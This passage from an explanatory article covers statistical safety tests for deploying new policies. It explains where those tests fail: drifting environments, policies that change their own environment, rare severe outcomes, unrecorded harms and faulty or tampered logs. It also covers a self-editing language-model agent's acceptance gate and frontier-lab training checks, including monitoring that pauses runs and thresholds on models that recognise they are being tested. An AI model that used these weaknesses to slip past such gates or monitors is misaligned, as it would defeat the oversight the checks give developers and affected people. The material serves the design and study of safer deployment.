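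5. Choose as the candidate the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound in the training set.
6. Use the test set to compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the existing policy, each at error level δ/2. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound is higher than the other policy's upper bound.

Flipping signs keeps each deviation at its original time and size. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws episodes at random, would not suit this problem because each episode happens only once, at a particular time, and the noise varies between episodes, especially if they came from different policies.

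In the example with B, a straight line through the ten weekly averages would correctly forecast 0.25. But with equal noise in every episode, a straight-line forecast for the next episode has about twice the standard error of a plain average, so it needs about four times as many episodes for the same precision. Step 6 is also stricter than necessary. If the two forecasts are independent and have equal standard errors, the candidate's must be 3.92 standard errors higher, whereas a direct 5% test of the difference would require only 2.33.

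The guarantee is approximate because Chandak and colleagues prove only that the confidence intervals reach the stated level as the number of episodes approaches infinity. They also reuse test data in later tests, as Daedalus2 does.

One experiment simulated a recommender system in which the reward for each product rose and fell with the seasons. The existing policy was nearly optimal at the start. The table gives the gain over that policy and, in brackets, how often the algorithm violated the safety requirement. The target violation rate was 5%, and the results are averages over 1,000 settings of each algorithm.

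| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that assumes stable conditions | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.62 (0.0%) | 0.85 (0.0%) | 0.73 (9.4%) |
| 1 | 0.28 (4.7%) | 0.12 (19.8%) | 0.22 (37.6%) |
| 2 | 0.21 (6.4%) | 0.07 (15.3%) | 0.16 (40.2%) |
| 3 | 0.18 (6.6%) | 0.07 (11.9%) | 0.19 (38.6%) |

The ordinary test did worst when conditions changed slowly. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster changes made the test's estimates noisier, so it passed fewer candidate policies and kept the existing one more often. An owner therefore has reason to worry even when conditions seem to change only a little.

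SPIN came much closer to the target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. Because step 6 is so strict, accurate bounds should have produced fewer errors. The bounds may have been too narrow, or reusing the test data may have had more effect than expected. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

A second experiment simulated a patient with type 1 diabetes whose sensitivity to insulin varied over time. Performance was not guaranteed to follow the assumed curve, but SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%. The ordinary test achieved a similar average gain but deployed harmful policies much more often.

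SPIN does not protect against sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or a competitor's overnight launch. The company can limit the harm by, for example, keeping a tenth of its visitors on the old policy after deployment. It can then compare both policies under the same conditions and switch back if the new one falls behind.

### Policies that change their own environment

SPIN also assumes that the changes would have happened under any policy. But suppose B earns 0.40 per session partly because it is unfamiliar. The current policy shows B to 10% of visitors, and B's return falls by 0.02 for each additional 10% of visitors who see it. A always earns 0.32, so the current policy earns 0.328.

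For a candidate policy that shows advertisement B to 90% of visitors, importance sampling predicts a return of 0.392. Once the candidate is running, B's return drops to 0.24, and the candidate earns 0.248. The weights correctly adjust for how often each advertisement appears, but the recorded clicks come from a time when B was rare. Forecasting can't help because B's return starts to decline only after the policy changes.

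Small steps with fresh data would reveal the problem. If the company raises B's share to 20%, it earns 0.332 and finds that B's return has fallen to 0.38. At 40%, it earns 0.328 again, so it has a reason to stop long before 90%.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a correction to the test itself. His system, SEA, is a language-model agent that edits the instructions and step limits around a fixed model. It runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks and computes a lower confidence bound on the average gain, at a level drawn from a shrinking error budget. It then subtracts a penalty:

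corrected bound = (lower bound on the gain) − ε · W₁

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' rewards, computed by sorting both lists of rewards and averaging the absolute differences between entries of the same rank. The factor ε represents how sensitive the environment is to the agent's changes. SEA accepts an edit if the corrected bound is no worse than a small permitted loss. For example, if the lower bound on the gain is 0.04 and W₁ is 0.06, the corrected bound is 0.01 at ε = 0.5 and −0.008 at ε = 0.8. If no loss is permitted, the edit passes only in the first case.

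The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal, and the test data do not determine it. W₁ is never smaller than the difference between the two average rewards, so the penalty removes at least a fraction ε of any measured gain. If ε is 1 or more and no loss is permitted, no edit can pass. W₁ also compares the versions only on the current tasks, so a small W₁ could still precede a large change in later tasks or users.

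Sengupta acknowledges that the correction requires a known limit on ε. SEA also widens its bound when a wild-bootstrap test detects a trend in the current version's results, but the theory behind that test covers only external changes. He describes the combination as "an empirical construct we do not prove safe". He left this gate out of his coding experiments because it took too long to run, so their results are not evidence that it works.

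### Rare outcomes behind a good average

Some tests can reveal the rare bad outcomes that a higher average return hides. Suppose a hospital compares two dosing policies:

| | Current policy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual return | 0.70, for 98% of patients | 0.80, for 96% of patients |
| Return after a severe reaction | 0.40, for 2% of patients | 0.10, for 4% of patients |
| Expected return | 0.694 | 0.772 |
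| Standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.137 |
| 5th percentile | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1st percentile | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.58 | 0.24 |

With enough data, the candidate policy will pass a test of expected return, even though it makes severe reactions twice as common and much worse. A test of the 5th percentile would also miss this, since fewer than 5% of patients are affected. The 1st percentile and the average of the worst 5% of returns both reveal it.

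The hospital can add a user-defined constraint on bad outcomes and test it with the same importance weights. Suppose it wants at least 98% of patients to have a return above 0.30. For each recorded trajectory, let

Z = w if R > 0.30, and Z = 0 otherwise.

The expected value of Z is the probability that a patient treated under the candidate has a return above 0.30. The hospital can compute a lower confidence bound on this probability, for example with the CI approach, and accept the candidate only if the bound is at least 0.98. Here the true probability is 0.96, so the candidate passes this test with probability at most δ. Counting good outcomes is safer than counting bad ones, because capped weights and missing actions can then only make the test stricter.

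The variance is the expected value of R² minus the square of the expected return, so to limit it the hospital needs an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second, each at δ/2. For the upper bound, it can use 1 minus a lower bound on the expected value of w(1 − R²). Variance is a less direct measure of harm, though, because it also rises when a few patients do unusually well.

Testing for very rare outcomes takes a lot of data, even without importance weights. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of patients have a severe reaction, the hospital needs 149 patients treated under the candidate policy with no severe reactions. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. When the data come from another policy, heavy-tailed weights can make these numbers far larger.

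### Harm that the reward leaves out

None of these tests can detect a harm that affects neither the reward nor a constraint. If one of two dosing policies causes falls at home that the hospital does not record, the two policies can have identical returns, and no amount of data will distinguish them.

Someone has to notice a harm and start recording it before a safety test can check for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. Similarly, a hospital whose old records don't include falls would have to start recording them before it could test a policy for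 them.

### Wrong action probabilities

Importance sampling also relies on the logged probability of every action. Suppose the log records B's probability as 10%, but a fault elsewhere in the software raises it to 20%. For a candidate that shows B to 90% of visitors, each session with B should have a weight of 4.5, but the company will use 9. If A earns 0.32 and B earns 0.25, the candidate's true expected return is 0.257, but its estimate will settle at about 0.48. Once there is enough data, the candidate will pass a test against a baseline of 0.32 almost every time.

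The company could detect this fault by averaging the weights. Correct weights average 1 if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, but these average 1.89. With long trajectories, the average varies too much for this check to be reliable, so the company should instead compare how often each action occurred with how often it should have occurred given the logged probabilities.

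Small errors in the logged probabilities also multiply over many steps. If the logged probability of the candidate's usual action is 5% too low, a trajectory that contains this action 20 times gets a weight about 2.8 times too large. If the logged probability is too high, the weight is too small, which can make a good candidate fail.

The guarantee can still hold if the owner can limit the error in the logged probabilities. If no true probability is more than 1.05 times the logged one, dividing each weight by 1.05 for every step keeps it no higher than the correct weight. Because returns are never negative, the lower bound then stays valid. This correction reduces a bound of 0.40 to 0.38 for one step and to 0.15 for 20 steps, and 0.15 will rarely be enough to pass.

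Estimated probabilities are harder to correct, and Chandak and colleagues warn that they may increase safety violations. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, but the records don't say which. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. The drug has no effect, and 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover. The records make the probability of treatment look like 50% for everyone. Importance sampling then estimates that 78% of patients would recover if all were treated, although the true rate would stay at 60%. Assigning treatment at random with known probabilities would remove the error, but collecting more of the same records would not.

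If someone can alter, delete or insert records, the trajectories are no longer a fair sample from the stated policies, and a confidence bound computed from them may not hold.

### Checks between stages of language-model training

Developers of large language models have begun to describe formal checks during reinforcement learning, though these differ in kind from HCPI's. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run continues on its most advanced models. The long-term aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about the risks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover reviews of the training data, tests of containment, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically.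 They also call for thresholds that block a run if models too often recognize that they are being tested, but the newspaper reports no accepted probability of a wrong decision comparable to δ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Reviewers assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, a broader question than whether its average return has fallen. It is also harder to set an error level for this question, because that would require a defined bad event and a representative sample of the situations in which it could occur. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous,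 and expects that unprincipled judgments and pressure to continue development will let dangerous models through.
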